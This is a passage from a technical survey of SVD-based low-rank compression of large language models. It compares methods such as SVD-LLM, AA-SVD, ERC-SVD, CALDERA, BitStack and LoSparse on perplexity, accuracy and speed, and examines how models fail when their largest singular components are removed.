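| 0.6 | Whitened SVD | 13.11 | 8.35 | 37% | 44% |

The original model has a perplexity of 5.68 and an accuracy of 55%. Guessing gives about 31% on the seven multiple-choice tests. At a keep ratio of 0.6, the whitened model had about a quarter of the original's margin over guessing before refinement and about half afterwards. Cutting further to 0.4 undoes that gain, leaving AA-SVD with a perplexity of 13.67 and an accuracy of 37%.

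After refinement, plain SVD comes within one point of the whitened version's accuracy at both sizes, though its perplexity stays higher. The BERT model that Hua and colleagues cut with plain SVD recovered almost fully, but it only tags names, and a general-purpose model has far more to relearn.

Corrections without gradient training recover less accuracy. Liu and colleagues started from SVD-LLM on Llama-1-7B at 0.4, which had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 53.74. Refitting the output-side factors by least squares lowered it to 43.56, the extra correction for the matrices that write into the token's vector to 38.25, and a better division of the budget to 32.57. AA-SVD reached 13.67 at the same size.

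Table labels that describe a method as fine-tuned may be unreliable. Sinha and Fleuret mark SVD-LLM's 13.11 at 0.6 as including fine-tuning, but their own score for the same whitened truncation without any refinement is also 13.11, so the entry doesn't show how much accuracy fine-tuning recovers.

### Comparison with structured pruning

Structured pruning deletes whole units of a model, such as attention heads, matrix columns or entire layers, and leaves an ordinary model with smaller matrices. A truncated SVD instead keeps the shape of every layer and lowers its rank.

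In the shared protocol, pruning does better than SVD-style methods when much of the model is removed. On Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 0.6, LLM-Pruner, a 2023 pruning method, has a C4 perplexity of 34.85. The best SVD-style method, MoDeGPT, has 51.82, and SVD-LLM has 1187.78. Pruning also gets worse more gradually as the model shrinks. The two approaches score about the same on multiple-choice tests, which again fail to show a difference. No method received recovery training, although pruning methods normally include some.

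On older models, SVD developers report that their methods beat pruning at equal memory. Liu and colleagues compared methods on Llama-1-7B using perplexity on WikiText-2, where lower is better. LACE-SVD scored 7.60 at 10 gigabytes, against 8.78 for the best pruned model, and 18.81 against 21.68 at 7 gigabytes. Sinha and Fleuret list a much wider lead for AA-SVD, with a perplexity of 8.35 at 7 gigabytes. However, that result is for a keep ratio of 0.6, at which Liu and colleagues measured 8.15 gigabytes for their own model, so it should probably be compared with the 8-gigabyte results. AA-SVD would still lead there, since the best pruned model scored 16.39.

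The comparison is less one-sided on accuracy. On Llama-2-7B at 0.6, Sinha and Fleuret list an average over five tests of 52% for AA-SVD, 53% for the pruning method Bonsai and 48% for LLM-Pruner. SVD-LLM, which has no refinement, gets 40%. SVD is competitive with pruning when it ends with refinement, but mostly not otherwise. The pruning scores come from other papers, and settling the comparison would take a run on Llama-3.1 with equal recovery training for both sides.

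### Why fewer parameters bring little speed

A compressed model reads a long prompt faster but writes its reply more slowly, which cancels most of the time saved. Shao and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B at 0.6, including one set of requests with 4,096-token prompts and 32-token replies. With SVD-LLM, the first token came 2.4 seconds earlier, but the whole request took 4.7 seconds instead of 4.9. The remaining 31 tokens therefore took roughly 3.6 seconds instead of 1.5.

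When a model reads a prompt, the graphics card multiplies each weight matrix by thousands of token vectors at once, so reducing the number of multiplications saves time. When the model generates text, each request adds one vector per step, and the card has to fetch the whole matrix from memory to multiply it by a few vectors.

With this model, the overhead that factoring adds outweighs the saving from fetching less. A token that used to need 224 matrix multiplications now needs 448 smaller ones, each with a fixed start-up overhead.

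The table gives Shao and colleagues' median times for a request with a 512-token prompt and a 512-token reply at a keep ratio of 0.8. A100, L40S and RTX A5000 are Nvidia graphics cards.

| | A100 | L40S | RTX A5000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.1 s | 11.9 s | 14.4 s |
| SVD-LLM | 11.3 s | 11.3 s | 20.9 s |
| Dobi-SVD | 10.0 s | 10.9 s | 21.0 s |
| Basis Sharing | 12.3 s | 16.6 s | 26.1 s |

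On the A100, the compressed models take 1.6 to 2 times as long as the original. On the L40S, SVD-LLM and Dobi-SVD are slightly faster. Dobi-SVD's time doesn't reflect factoring alone, because its software can use the full matrix where the rank is high. Pruned models should avoid the slowdown because they still do one multiplication per matrix, but Shao and colleagues timed them under a much lighter load, so those times aren't comparable with the ones here.

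The methods' developers report speedups. Thoma and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an A100 with four requests at a time, 1,024-token prompts and 256-token replies, and measured 1.14 times the original speed at a keep ratio of 0.8, 1.61 times at 0.4 and 2.01 times at 0.2. Liu and colleagues ran Llama-1-7B on an H200 and measured 1.26 times at 0.8, 1.51 times at 0.6 and 1.97 times at 0.4. Differences in software, the ratio of prompt to reply tokens, and the number of simultaneous requests could each explain the gap between these results and those from the shared protocol.

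Even on these numbers, doubling the speed takes a keep ratio of 0.4 or lower. At 0.4 in the shared protocol, no method tested on Qwen3-8B scored above 38% on the multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 36%. At 0.8, the model is still usable for some purposes, and the developers report speed gains of 14% to 26%. The memory saving is more dependable. Llama-1-7B shrinks from 12.9 to 10.55 gigabytes at 0.8, which can be enough to fit a model on a given graphics card.

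## What can be done with the residual part besides discarding it?

At a keep ratio of 0.6, the retained part's performance has usually dropped sharply, and much of what it lacks is in the residual part. Several methods use some storage to recover part of that.

### Approximating the residual part again

The most direct idea is to factor the residual part too and add the result to the retained part. With plain SVD this achieves nothing. Suppose the first cut keeps $k_1$ components. The residual part then consists of components $k_1+1$ onwards, so its $k_2$ largest components are simply the next ones in the list:

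$$W_{k_1} + \sum_{j=k_1+1}^{k_1+k_2} \sigma_j u_j v_j^\top = W_{k_1+k_2}.$$

One truncation at rank $k_1+k_2$ gives the same matrix for the same storage.

*ERC-SVD* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as ResSVD, produces a different matrix because it uses a different decomposition for each step. It applies SVD-LLM's whitened truncation first, then plain SVD to what is left. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at a keep ratio of 0.7, about 1,331 components come from the whitened step and 102 from the plain one.

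The ERC-SVD paper proves that the sum lies closer to $W$ than a single whitened truncation of the same rank. The proof is correct, but distance from $W$ is a poor measure of quality. Plain SVD gets closer still, by the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, yet in the paper's tests on Llama-2-7B at a keep ratio of 0.8 its WikiText-2 perplexity is about 18,000, against 7.63 for ERC-SVD. On the calibration inputs, a single whitened truncation already has the smallest output error of any matrix of its rank, as Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues (2026) also derive in *LatentLLM*. The second step can only increase that error or leave it unchanged.

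The second step can reduce the weight error while increasing the output error on the calibration text. For example, let $W$ be diagonal with entries 3, 2 and 1, and let the three inputs have average squares of 1, 0.1 and 4 in the calibration text. A whitened truncation to rank 2 drops the entry 2, whose input is nearly always small. The output error is $2^2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ and the weight error is 4. The two-step method keeps the 3 first, and then plain SVD picks the 2 over the 1. Its output error on the calibration text is $1^2 \times 4 = 4$, but its weight error is only 1. If the three inputs have equal average squares in users' text, the second matrix is better. The residual step therefore helps protect against calibration text that doesn't resemble later text.

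The results fit this interpretation. Bai and colleagues calibrated on WikiText-2. At a keep ratio of 0.8, ERC-SVD's perplexity is 9% lower than SVD-LLM's on WikiText-2, 27% lower on C4 and 68% lower on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. But ERC-SVD also changes which layers are compressed. It compresses only the later layers, so that no error enters early and builds up through the model. To remove 20% of a 32-layer model by compressing only the last 16 layers, it would have to remove 40% of each. It tries compressing different numbers of layers and picks the number that gives the smallest error in the last layer's output.

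The table separates the two changes, using C4 perplexity for Llama-2-7B. The original model scores 7.28.

| Keep ratio | SVD-LLM | With the residual step only | With the last layers only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34.96 | 30.68 | 24.77 | 23.28 |
| 0.6 | 61.96 | 54.19 | 45.13 | 43.19 |
| 0.5 | 129.71 | 126.61 | 117.79 | 100.34 |
| 0.4 | 263.02 | 256.38 | 260.01 | 255.70 |

At 0.7 and 0.6, sparing the early layers gives nearly all of the gain by itself. The residual step helps, but modestly.

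There is also a simpler way to hedge. Adding a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to the input statistics $C$ before whitening gives

$$\|(W-B)(C+\lambda I)^{1/2}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|(W-B)x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W-B\|_F^2,$$

which is the output error plus $\lambda$ times the weight error. A single SVD minimises this sum exactly, so for any given $\lambda$ no two-step method of the same rank can do better on it. Koike-Akino and colleagues already add such a term, to make the estimate of $C$ more reliable.

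### Fitting more components into the same space

Koike-Akino and colleagues also recover some of the residual part at no cost in storage. The two thin factors of a rank-$k$ matrix are not unique. One can multiply the output-side factor by any invertible $k$ by $k$ matrix $J$ and the input-side factor by its inverse, and the product stays the same. If $J$ consists of the first $k$ columns of the input-side factor, those columns turn into an identity matrix, which needs no storage and no multiplication. (If they are not invertible, one can reorder the columns first.) The storage falls from $k(m+n)$ to

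$$k(m+n) - k^2,$$

which is less than $mn$ for every $k$ below full rank. The break-even rank of the first section disappears. At a keep ratio of 0.8, a 4096 by 4096 matrix can then hold 2,264 components instead of 1,638, and at 0.6 it can hold 1,505 instead of 1,228.

On Qwen3-8B cut by 40%, LatentLLM has a perplexity of 40.8 on C4, compared with 71.1 for whitening alone and 15.4 for the original model. LatentLLM also factors related matrices jointly, so its use of the residual accounts for only part of the improvement over whitening alone.

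### Keeping the residual part at low precision

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation uses fewer bits by rounding each weight to one of a small number of levels. The residual part is a good candidate for quantisation because it has many entries, most of them small.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. Factors of rank 256 hold 2.1 million numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 12.5% of the original memory. Storing every residual entry at 4 bits takes up another 25%, for a total of 37.5%. Factors of rank 768 alone would take up the same amount of memory.

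The made-up matrix from the section on spectra, with a steep start and a long body, has a tail energy of 39% at rank 256 and about 25% at rank 768. By comparison, rounding bell-curve numbers to 16 well-chosen levels leaves an error of about 1.2% of their energy, and 64 levels leave about 0.1%.

| What is stored, at 37.5% of the original memory | Error, as a share of the matrix's energy |
|---|---|
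| Rank 768 factors | about 25% |
| Rank 256 factors plus a 4-bit residual part | about 0.5% |
| The whole matrix at 6 bits, no factors | about 0.1% |

Keeping a crude residual part is about fifty times better than discarding it, but the last row weakens the case for combining it with low-rank factors. Each extra bit cuts the squared rounding error to roughly a quarter, so the two bits per entry that the factors use would reduce the error more if they went to extra precision instead, at least on this matrix. The factors are worth adding only if they take few bits.

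This is why Saha, Sagan and colleagues (2024) round the factors as well. Their method, CALDERA, introduced in *Compressing Large Language Models using Low Rank and Low Precision Decomposition*, approximates $W$ as $Q + LR$, where $Q$ is a full table at 2 bits per entry and $L$ and $R$ are thin factors at 4 bits. On a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 256 then adds half a bit per entry. Using that half bit for finer rounding instead would roughly halve the rounding error, while taking out the largest components first cuts it to 39% in the example, so the factors now reduce the error by about enough to justify their storage.

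CALDERA first rounds $W$ without any factors. It then fits the factors to the rounding error, rounds $W - LR$ again, refits, and keeps the best pair it finds. Each fit minimises the output error on calibration inputs. The factors both hold the large components and correct the rounding, so $Q + LR$ is no longer strictly a retained part plus a residual part.

On Llama 3 8B, with an average of 2.4 bits per weight, CALDERA reaches a C4 perplexity of 9.56, against 7.01 for the original and 15.6 for the same 2-bit rounding without factors. That is 1.4 times the original perplexity at 15% of the memory. LEMS with KFAC-SVD, which discards the residual part, multiplied the same model's C4 perplexity by 6.7 at a keep ratio of 0.6. (The two teams measured on texts of different lengths, so the ratios are a better comparison than the raw scores.)

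A fairer comparison is between methods that use the same number of bits. Within CALDERA, rank-256 factors at 4 bits gave a perplexity of 9.56, while rank-64 factors at 16 bits, which take the same space, gave 10.5. CALDERA's advantage over 2-bit rounding alone shrank from about 6 points of C4 perplexity to about 1 after Saha and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of extra parameters in both versions.

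None of these methods reduces the arithmetic, since the full table still needs all $mn$ multiplications and the factors add $k(m+n)$ more. CALDERA runs faster than the unquantised model because the graphics card has less data to fetch, but it is a little slower than a model stored in plain 2-bit form.

### Keeping a few entries of the residual part

The other compact form for the residual part is a sparse matrix, one that is mostly zeros. *Compression Trinity* (2026), an overview of such combinations, traces the idea to robust principal component analysis, a classical method that splits a data matrix into a low-rank matrix and a sparse one.

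Storing a sparse residual requires recording the positions of its non-zero entries. If this takes one bit per entry, the 25% budget of the 4-bit table is enough to store about 19% of the residual entries at 16 bits. In SLTrain's experiment, adding back the largest 3% of the entries still left the model badly damaged, which suggests that the many small entries matter together.

*LoSparse* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the bookkeeping by deleting whole columns of the residual part. It splits each matrix with plain SVD, keeps the residual part exactly, and then trains the model on a task. During training, it scores each residual column by how much the training error responds to its weights, and gradually removes the lowest-scoring columns. More columns can be removed because the retained part holds what they have in common.

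With 10% of its weights left, DeBERTaV3-base (a Microsoft model of BERT's generation) scored 81.7% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The best pure pruning method scored 79.7%, and the full model scored 90.5%. On BERT, the two methods scored within a point of each other. The researchers trained these small models on each task while cutting their weights, so the results are weak evidence about how a general-purpose model would perform without such training.

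The order of the two steps matters because a single huge entry creates a large singular component of its own, which takes 8,192 numbers to store in the factors of a 4096 by 4096 matrix but only one number in a sparse table. *Hierarchical Sparse Plus Low Rank Compression of LLM* (2026) therefore removes the largest entries first and applies the SVD to the remainder. *3BASiL* (2026) fits the two parts together on calibration inputs, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights that serves a similar purpose to the $\lambda$ term above.

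### Leaving some columns or neurons whole

Truncation does not hurt all of a matrix equally. Xv, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CPSVD*, found that a minority of columns carry far more of the truncation error than the rest. In the layout used here, each column multiplies one input number. Their method factors the matrix once, ranks the columns by error, stores the worst $c$ columns exactly and factors only the others. For a fixed budget, the split rank $k$ must satisfy

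$$mc + k(m+n-c) \le \text{budget}.$$

Storing a column exactly takes $m$ numbers, whereas storing it in factored form takes $k$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at a keep ratio of 0.8, exempting 410 columns from factoring lowers the split rank from 1,638 to 1,508. How much this helps depends on the matrix. In the first layer of Llama-1-7B, searching for the best $c$ cut the error by over 90% in the attention-output matrix, by about a third in the second feed-forward matrix, and by less than 10% in the others.

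The column scores are rough because they treat each input as if it varied alone. In the earlier two-by-two example, the two inputs rise and fall together, so the column errors nearly cancel. Keeping the smaller component leaves a true output error of 4, although the errors of the two columns add up to 40. Searching for the $c$ with the lowest reconstruction error limits the harm, but it can't correct a bad ranking of the columns.

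CPSVD also divides the budget unevenly, both among layers and among the matrices of each layer. On Llama-1-7B at a keep ratio of 0.6, the uneven division alone lowered C4 perplexity from 57.3 to 34.3, and exempting columns lowered it further to 25.9. Exempting columns had a smaller effect on the calibration text, where perplexity went from 11.7 to 10.9. On Llama-2-7B at the same size, CPSVD scores 31.76 on C4, against the 43.19 reported in the ERC-SVD paper. It is still behind the best methods that discard the whole residual part, AA-SVD and KFAC-SVD with LEMS, which both score about 19 on Llama-1-7B.

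*FFSplit* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead spares certain neurons, which are the numbers between the two matrices of a feed-forward sublayer. Deleting a neuron causes an error equal to the size of its outputs times the size of the weights that multiply them, and a few "heavy hitter" neurons have large outputs for almost any text. FFSplit leaves the top 25% of neurons whole in both matrices and factors the rest down to 10% of full rank.

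After a few epochs of fine-tuning, BERT-base with 43% fewer parameters (not counting token embeddings) averaged 81.1 on seven language tests, compared with 81.4 for the original. Plain low-rank factoring at the same size averaged 78.0. (The paper reports 79.8, but its seven scores average 78.0.) Over half of the gap between the two compressed models comes from CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability.

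FFSplit also works with quantisation, storing the heavy hitters in 8 bits and everything else in 3. With simple rounding, this cut the WikiText-2 perplexity of OPT-6.7B, an open Meta model, from 43.16 to 23.88. The gain was much smaller with AWQ, a better rounding method that already protects important weights, where perplexity fell from 12.99 to 12.90.

### Ladders of partial models

The free memory on a phone or laptop changes from minute to minute, and a single SVD file lets the device adjust the model's size to fit, because the components are ordered by singular value. The factors for rank 819 are the first 819 columns and rows of the factors for rank 1,638. A device could load a square matrix at rank 819, a keep ratio of 0.4, and add components until it reached rank 1,638, a keep ratio of 0.8. However, most of the sizes in that range are below the keep ratio at which accuracy drops sharply.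 The smaller factors also stop being part of the larger ones if they are trained for one size, as in AA-SVD, or stored with an identity block.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BitStack*, built a ladder that works better by changing what each step holds. They scale the matrix by the typical size of its inputs and split it into a table of signs and a table of absolute values. They apply a low-rank SVD to the absolute values only. The signs cost one bit per weight and the thin factors very little, so a block costs about one bit per weight. They subtract the block from the matrix and repeat the procedure on the remainder:

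$$W \approx \sum_{i} S_i \odot (A_i B_i^\top),$$

where $S_i$ holds the signs, $A_iB_i^\top$ approximates the absolute values and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

The sign table makes this efficient. For a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, the right signs times one constant capture $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the energy. Ordinary factors with the same storage, rank 128 at 16 bits for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, would capture little more than 10%. Because BitStack's blocks don't have low rank, it can also handle the long, flat body of a trained matrix.

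To decide the loading order, the researchers measure how much each block lowers perplexity on calibration text. No matrix gets its third block before every matrix has its second, which keeps the search small. The table shows WikiText-2 perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B. The whole model takes 15,316 megabytes and has a perplexity of 6.24. AWQ needs a separate file for each row of the table.

| Memory | BitStack | AWQ |
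|---|---|---|
| 3,877 MB | 79.28 | about 1.5 million |
| 4,506 MB | 12.55 | 17.01 |
| 4,709 MB | 10.91 | 8.06 |
| 5,338 MB | 8.39 | 7.12 |
| 5,541 MB | 8.14 | 6.63 |

BitStack is far better than AWQ at the smallest sizes, but its flexibility comes with higher perplexity than AWQ's from 4,709 megabytes up, the sizes people would most want to use.

*Single Parent Family* (Hajimolahoseini, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2024) produces models of several sizes by repeated factoring. The researchers factor a 7-billion-parameter model, train it on 250 million tokens to recover, factor it again at a lower rank, and so on. When refactoring, they split only the output-side factor and multiply the extra piece into the input-side one, so each weight matrix remains a product of two matrices. Training changes the weights each time, so the smaller models are not contained in the larger ones, and a device that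 needs the 4.9, 4.1 and 3.1 billion-parameter versions must store all 12.1 billion parameters.

The smaller models' quality is also modest. The 3.1-billion-parameter version of Mistral 7B averages 45.6% on four tests, about the same as similarly sized models trained from scratch on hundreds of times more text. But on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, it scores 26.5%, compared with 59.6% for the original model and 25% for guessing. Most of that loss has already occurred at 4.9 billion parameters, where the score is 30.9%.

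Another option is to train nested models from the start. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026) trains three nested models with 3 billion parameters in total, whereas a conventional suite of three separate models has 5.2 billion. This requires a new training run, so it can't help with an existing model.

In a ladder, the blocks are ordered by usefulness, every rung must be a usable model, and the device normally stops before the last block. In a two-way split between machines, each matrix is cut once, both parts are used in every computation, and neither has to work alone.

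### The retained part as a fast draft

There is one use in which the small part would work alone and the full model would still decide the answer. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. *SDFP* (2026), which uses a pruned model as the draft, gives the standard rule. If the draft gave a token probability $q$ and the full model gives it $p$, the check accepts the token with probability

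$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right).$$

At the first rejection, the full model supplies a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same statistics as if the full model had generated it alone, and a poor draft only makes generation slower.

No published system seems to use the retained part as a draft model, though it looks well suited to the role because it is small and adding the residual part gives the full model. The systems that build a draft into the full model use lower-precision weights instead. In *BitNest* (2026), the draft is a 4-bit version of every weight, and the full model adds a 4-bit refinement on a scale sixteen times finer. For example, with a coarse step of 0.1, a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.4 in the draft, and six fine steps of 0.00625 bring it to 0.4375. *BS-Spec* (2026) drafts with some of the bits of each weight and checks with all of them.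 *From Quarter to All* (2025) extracts a 4-bit draft from the bits of the ordinary 16-bit weights.

The timings in the previous section suggest why. A draft model writes one token at a time, and factored models can be slower than the original at this. If the draft proposes four tokens per check, each round yields at most five tokens, four from the draft and one from the full model. If the draft is as slow as the full model, a round takes at least as long as five ordinary steps, so there is no speedup even if every drafted token is accepted. A draft with a much smaller split rank would be faster, but the full model would reject most of its tokens.

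## How well does a model work without its largest components?

Deleting a model's largest singular components is the opposite of compression, which keeps them and deletes the rest. The resulting model can fail completely, even though it still has almost all of its singular components.

### Deleting the largest components of one matrix

In 2024, Refael and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. In each trial, they deleted up to a few hundred of the largest components from one weight matrix in one layer, such as the query matrix, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured perplexity on WikiText. They then averaged the results over all layers to get one curve for each type of matrix.

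In each model, a few types of matrix were so sensitive that deleting fewer than ten components from a single matrix raised perplexity from about 10 to thousands. Ten components of a 4096 by 4096 matrix contain about 1/80,000 as many numbers as Llama 2 7B has parameters. The sensitive types differed from model to model, so Refael and colleagues recommend splitting every matrix in a chosen layer.

Perplexity has no upper limit, so one broken layer can dominate the averages. If the deletion left perplexity at 10 for 31 of the 32 layers and raised it to 100,000 for the remaining one, the average would be 3,135. So the curves show that some layers break when they lose ten components, but not that a typical layer does.

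*Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* compares the effect of removing BERT's largest components with the effect of removing others. The researchers sorted each layer's singular values into tenths, deleted one tenth at a time and measured how far the model's score on a language task fell.

| | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Fifth tenth | Ninth tenth | Smallest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
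| Average singular value, plain SVD | 2.67 | 1.93 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Drop in score, plain SVD | 25.4% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Drop in score, Fisher-weighted SVD | 24.1% | 6.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Deleting the largest tenth of the components does almost four times as much damage as deleting the second tenth, though their singular values are on average only 1.4 times as large. Fisher weighting removes the odd jump at the small end and hardly changes the large end, so the importance of the largest components doesn't depend on how they are sorted.

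BERT seems to tolerate the removal better here than the models in the SLIP experiment did, since it kept three quarters of its score after losing 77 components from each matrix. The choice of test may explain the difference. When Staats and colleagues deleted the largest tenth of the components from a BERT model already fine-tuned on BoolQ, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

### Skipping whole layers

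Refael and colleagues also skipped whole layers to find out which ones matter most. A layer is easy to skip because it only adds its results to the token vectors, which otherwise pass through unchanged. They skipped 1, 3, 5 or 7 consecutive layers, moved this window along the model and measured perplexity at each position.

Skipping early layers damaged the model severely. Skipping the last few did less damage, and skipping middle layers did the least. Refael and colleagues therefore concentrate their splits at the beginning and end of the model.

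This test removes both parts of every matrix in the skipped layers, so it can't show that early layers are important because of their largest components. It only narrows down which layers to examine. Skipping early layers also affects more of the model, because every later layer has to work with the damaged vectors.

### Why so few numbers matter so much

The best available explanation comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that a few entries in the token vectors can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B, they occur only at positions 1415 and 2533 in the vector, and only for the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the input text, and the model uses them as constants that it needs to work.

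*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these massive activations arise in the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early sublayers, nearly always feed-forward ones, create them. They persist through the middle layers until one or a few late sublayers cancel them by adding values of nearly equal size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 layers creates them and the 31st cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, the seventh of 36 layers creates them and the last two cancel them.

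The feed-forward sublayers in these models have three matrices. Two of them multiply the same input, the model multiplies their outputs together entry by entry, and the third matrix maps the product back to a token vector. The output therefore grows roughly with the square of the input. For the affected tokens, the output at an affected position $i$ is approximately

$$\lambda_i\,(s^\top h)^2,$$

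where $h$ is the normalised input vector, $s$ is a direction of length 1 and $\lambda_i$ is an unusually large number. All the affected positions share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together.

The normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a model with $d = 4096$. If it points in a random direction, its squared cosine with $s$ is about 1/4096, so the output is about $\lambda_i$. If it is at 45 degrees to $s$, the squared cosine is 1/2 and the output is $2048\lambda_i$. The sublayer could therefore still produce a spike if most of its matrices were ordinary, as long as this one direction is intact.

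Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the third matrix has a few abnormally large entries at the affected positions. Such an entry produces a large component in the SVD. For example, a 4096 by 11,008 matrix (the shape in Llama 2 7B) filled with random numbers of standard deviation 0.01 has singular values that are all below about 1.7. Changing one entry to 5 adds a component with a singular value slightly above 5. The SLIP experiment would delete this component first, so the later layers would never receive the constants they rely on.

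This would also explain the layer-skipping results. Skipping the second layer of Llama 2 7B prevents the massive activations from forming, and skipping the 31st leaves them in place when the model computes its answer. This link is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have deleted the largest components from one of these sublayers and checked whether the massive activations disappear.

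Other studies also find that the mechanism depends on a small part of the model. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024), disturbing one position in the weight matrices of Llama 2 13B made the model produce nonsense, while disturbing two randomly chosen positions had almost no effect. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues report that a single input number controls whether massive activations appear. When that number is extreme enough, the output becomes a mixture of a few columns of the third matrix.

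The SVD of a weight matrix may still miss part of what causes the spikes. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B the spikes come from unusually large feed-forward weights together with unusually large scaling factors in the preceding normalisation step. These factors are separate parameters, so the SVD leaves them out when ranking components unless an engineer first multiplies them into the weight matrix.

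The largest components also matter more generally because they align with real inputs, as described earlier. Staats and colleagues saw this alignment in every type of matrix in Pythia after only 1,000 training steps, whereas the smallest components of the feed-forward matrices aligned with the inputs only late in training. The largest components align with inputs in far more than one or two layers, so deleting them should do some harm almost everywhere, even where it doesn't break the model.

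Newer models may not be equally fragile. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) set the few most critical weights of a model to zero. This seriously damaged OLMo, an open research model, but removing the largest weights of Google's Gemma-2-9B was harmless. Weight size alone was a poor predictor of damage, since the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The largest weights are not the same as the largest singular components, so these results don't directly test the SLIP finding, but they are a reason to repeat the SLIP experiment on newer models.

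Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the model's design, without making it worse at predicting text. Models learn to depend on these activations during training, so one trained without them might lose less performance when its largest components are deleted.

### The two halves compared

Refael and colleagues settled on about 50 hidden components per matrix. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a retained part of this size has a keep ratio of

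$$\frac{50 \times (4096 + 4096)}{4096 \times 4096} \approx 0.024 .$$

The table compares the two parts at this split rank. It uses the made-up matrix from the section on spectra, the one with a steep start and a long body.

| | Retained part alone | Residual part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored | 409,600 | 16.8 million |
| Share of the matrix's energy | 54% | 46% |
| Largest output error for an input of length 1 | 2 | 50 |

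For inputs that point in random directions, the retained part misses 46% of the output's energy on average, and the residual part misses 54%. The two parts differ much more in the worst case, because the residual part outputs zero for an input along the largest component, and real inputs tend to point in such directions.

When only one matrix is cut, the retained part can do much better than the residual part. In the LASER tests, GPT-J recalled more facts with 1% of one matrix's components than with all of them. Comparing this result with the SLIP averages somewhat favors the retained part, because Sharma and colleagues chose the matrix that gave the best result, whereas those averages include the most sensitive layers.

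The advantage disappears when every matrix is cut. Qwen3-8B already performed close to chance at a keep ratio of 0.4, and a model made only of the 50 retained components above would keep about one-sixteenth as much. It would be useless, at least without a great deal of retraining, and so would the residual part if the split covers the sensitive layers.

### Can training repair the residual part?

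A model that fails when some components are missing may still be easy to repair. Refael and colleagues tested this with five versions of the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2. They varied how many components they deleted from each matrix and how many layers they cut at the beginning and end of the model. Before any repair, all five versions did no better than chance.

They then trained each version for ten epochs (ten passes through the data) on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. As a control, they did the same with a copy of Phi-2 whose parameters they had replaced by random numbers. They used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only a small addition to it:

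$$W + BA, \qquad B \text{ is } m \times r, \quad A \text{ is } r \times n .$$

The product $BA$ has rank at most $r$, which is usually between 8 and 128. The product normally starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

The smaller the share of the model's computation that stayed in the residual part, the harder the model was to repair. Versions with a share of 92% to 97.5% were difficult to repair.

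This is a weak test, though LoRA was a reasonable form of repair because the residual part lacks a low-rank matrix and LoRA adds one. In the made-up example, a rank-8 addition could restore 85% of the missing energy if training found the right matrix.

The training used little data. Alpaca has a few million tokens, and repeating it ten times adds little new information. By comparison, Hajimolahoseini and colleagues used 250 million tokens for each round of recovery after factoring a 7-billion-parameter model. The control doesn't help much either. LoRA training on Alpaca can't turn random numbers into a language model, so if a version ends up no better than the control, that shows only that this amount of training was too small to tell them apart.

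High perplexity also doesn't necessarily mean lasting damage. Sinha and Fleuret's refinement used very little data to bring the perplexity of a Llama-1-7B model truncated with plain SVD from about 20,000 back to nearly normal. But they could train each layer to match the original layer's output, which someone with only the residual part can't do.

However, Staats and colleagues also deleted the largest tenth of the singular values from BERT before fine-tuning it on BoolQ. Accuracy stayed well below normal even after fine-tuning, unlike when they deleted the smallest tenth. This supports the idea that the largest components are harder to relearn than the rest. But BoolQ is also a small training set, and a tenth of every matrix is a much larger cut than 50 components in selected layers of Phi-2.

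*SLIP-SEC* adds no experiments, so the repair test results still come from one small model from 2023. The test may not show how easily someone could copy a model, because they could also use the full model's answers.

### Training one part while the other stays fixed

Two fine-tuning methods use the same split and train only one of the two parts. They give indirect evidence about the parts, because the model still uses both in every multiplication, but they show what happens when each part changes.

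*PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) puts the $r$ largest components into LoRA's two thin matrices and trains those, keeping the rest fixed. *MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the $r$ smallest components and fixes all the others. In both cases, the two parts sum to the original matrix when training starts.

Each paper reports that its own method wins. After training Llama 2 7B on 100,000 mathematics examples, Meng and colleagues measured an accuracy of 53.1% on GSM8K for PiSSA, 42.3% for ordinary LoRA and 49.1% for training all the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison at the same rank of 128, once with PiSSA's training settings and once with their own. These are the GSM8K scores:

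| Training settings | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA's settings | 41.5% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| MiLoRA's settings | 56.6% | 51.3% | 58.6% |

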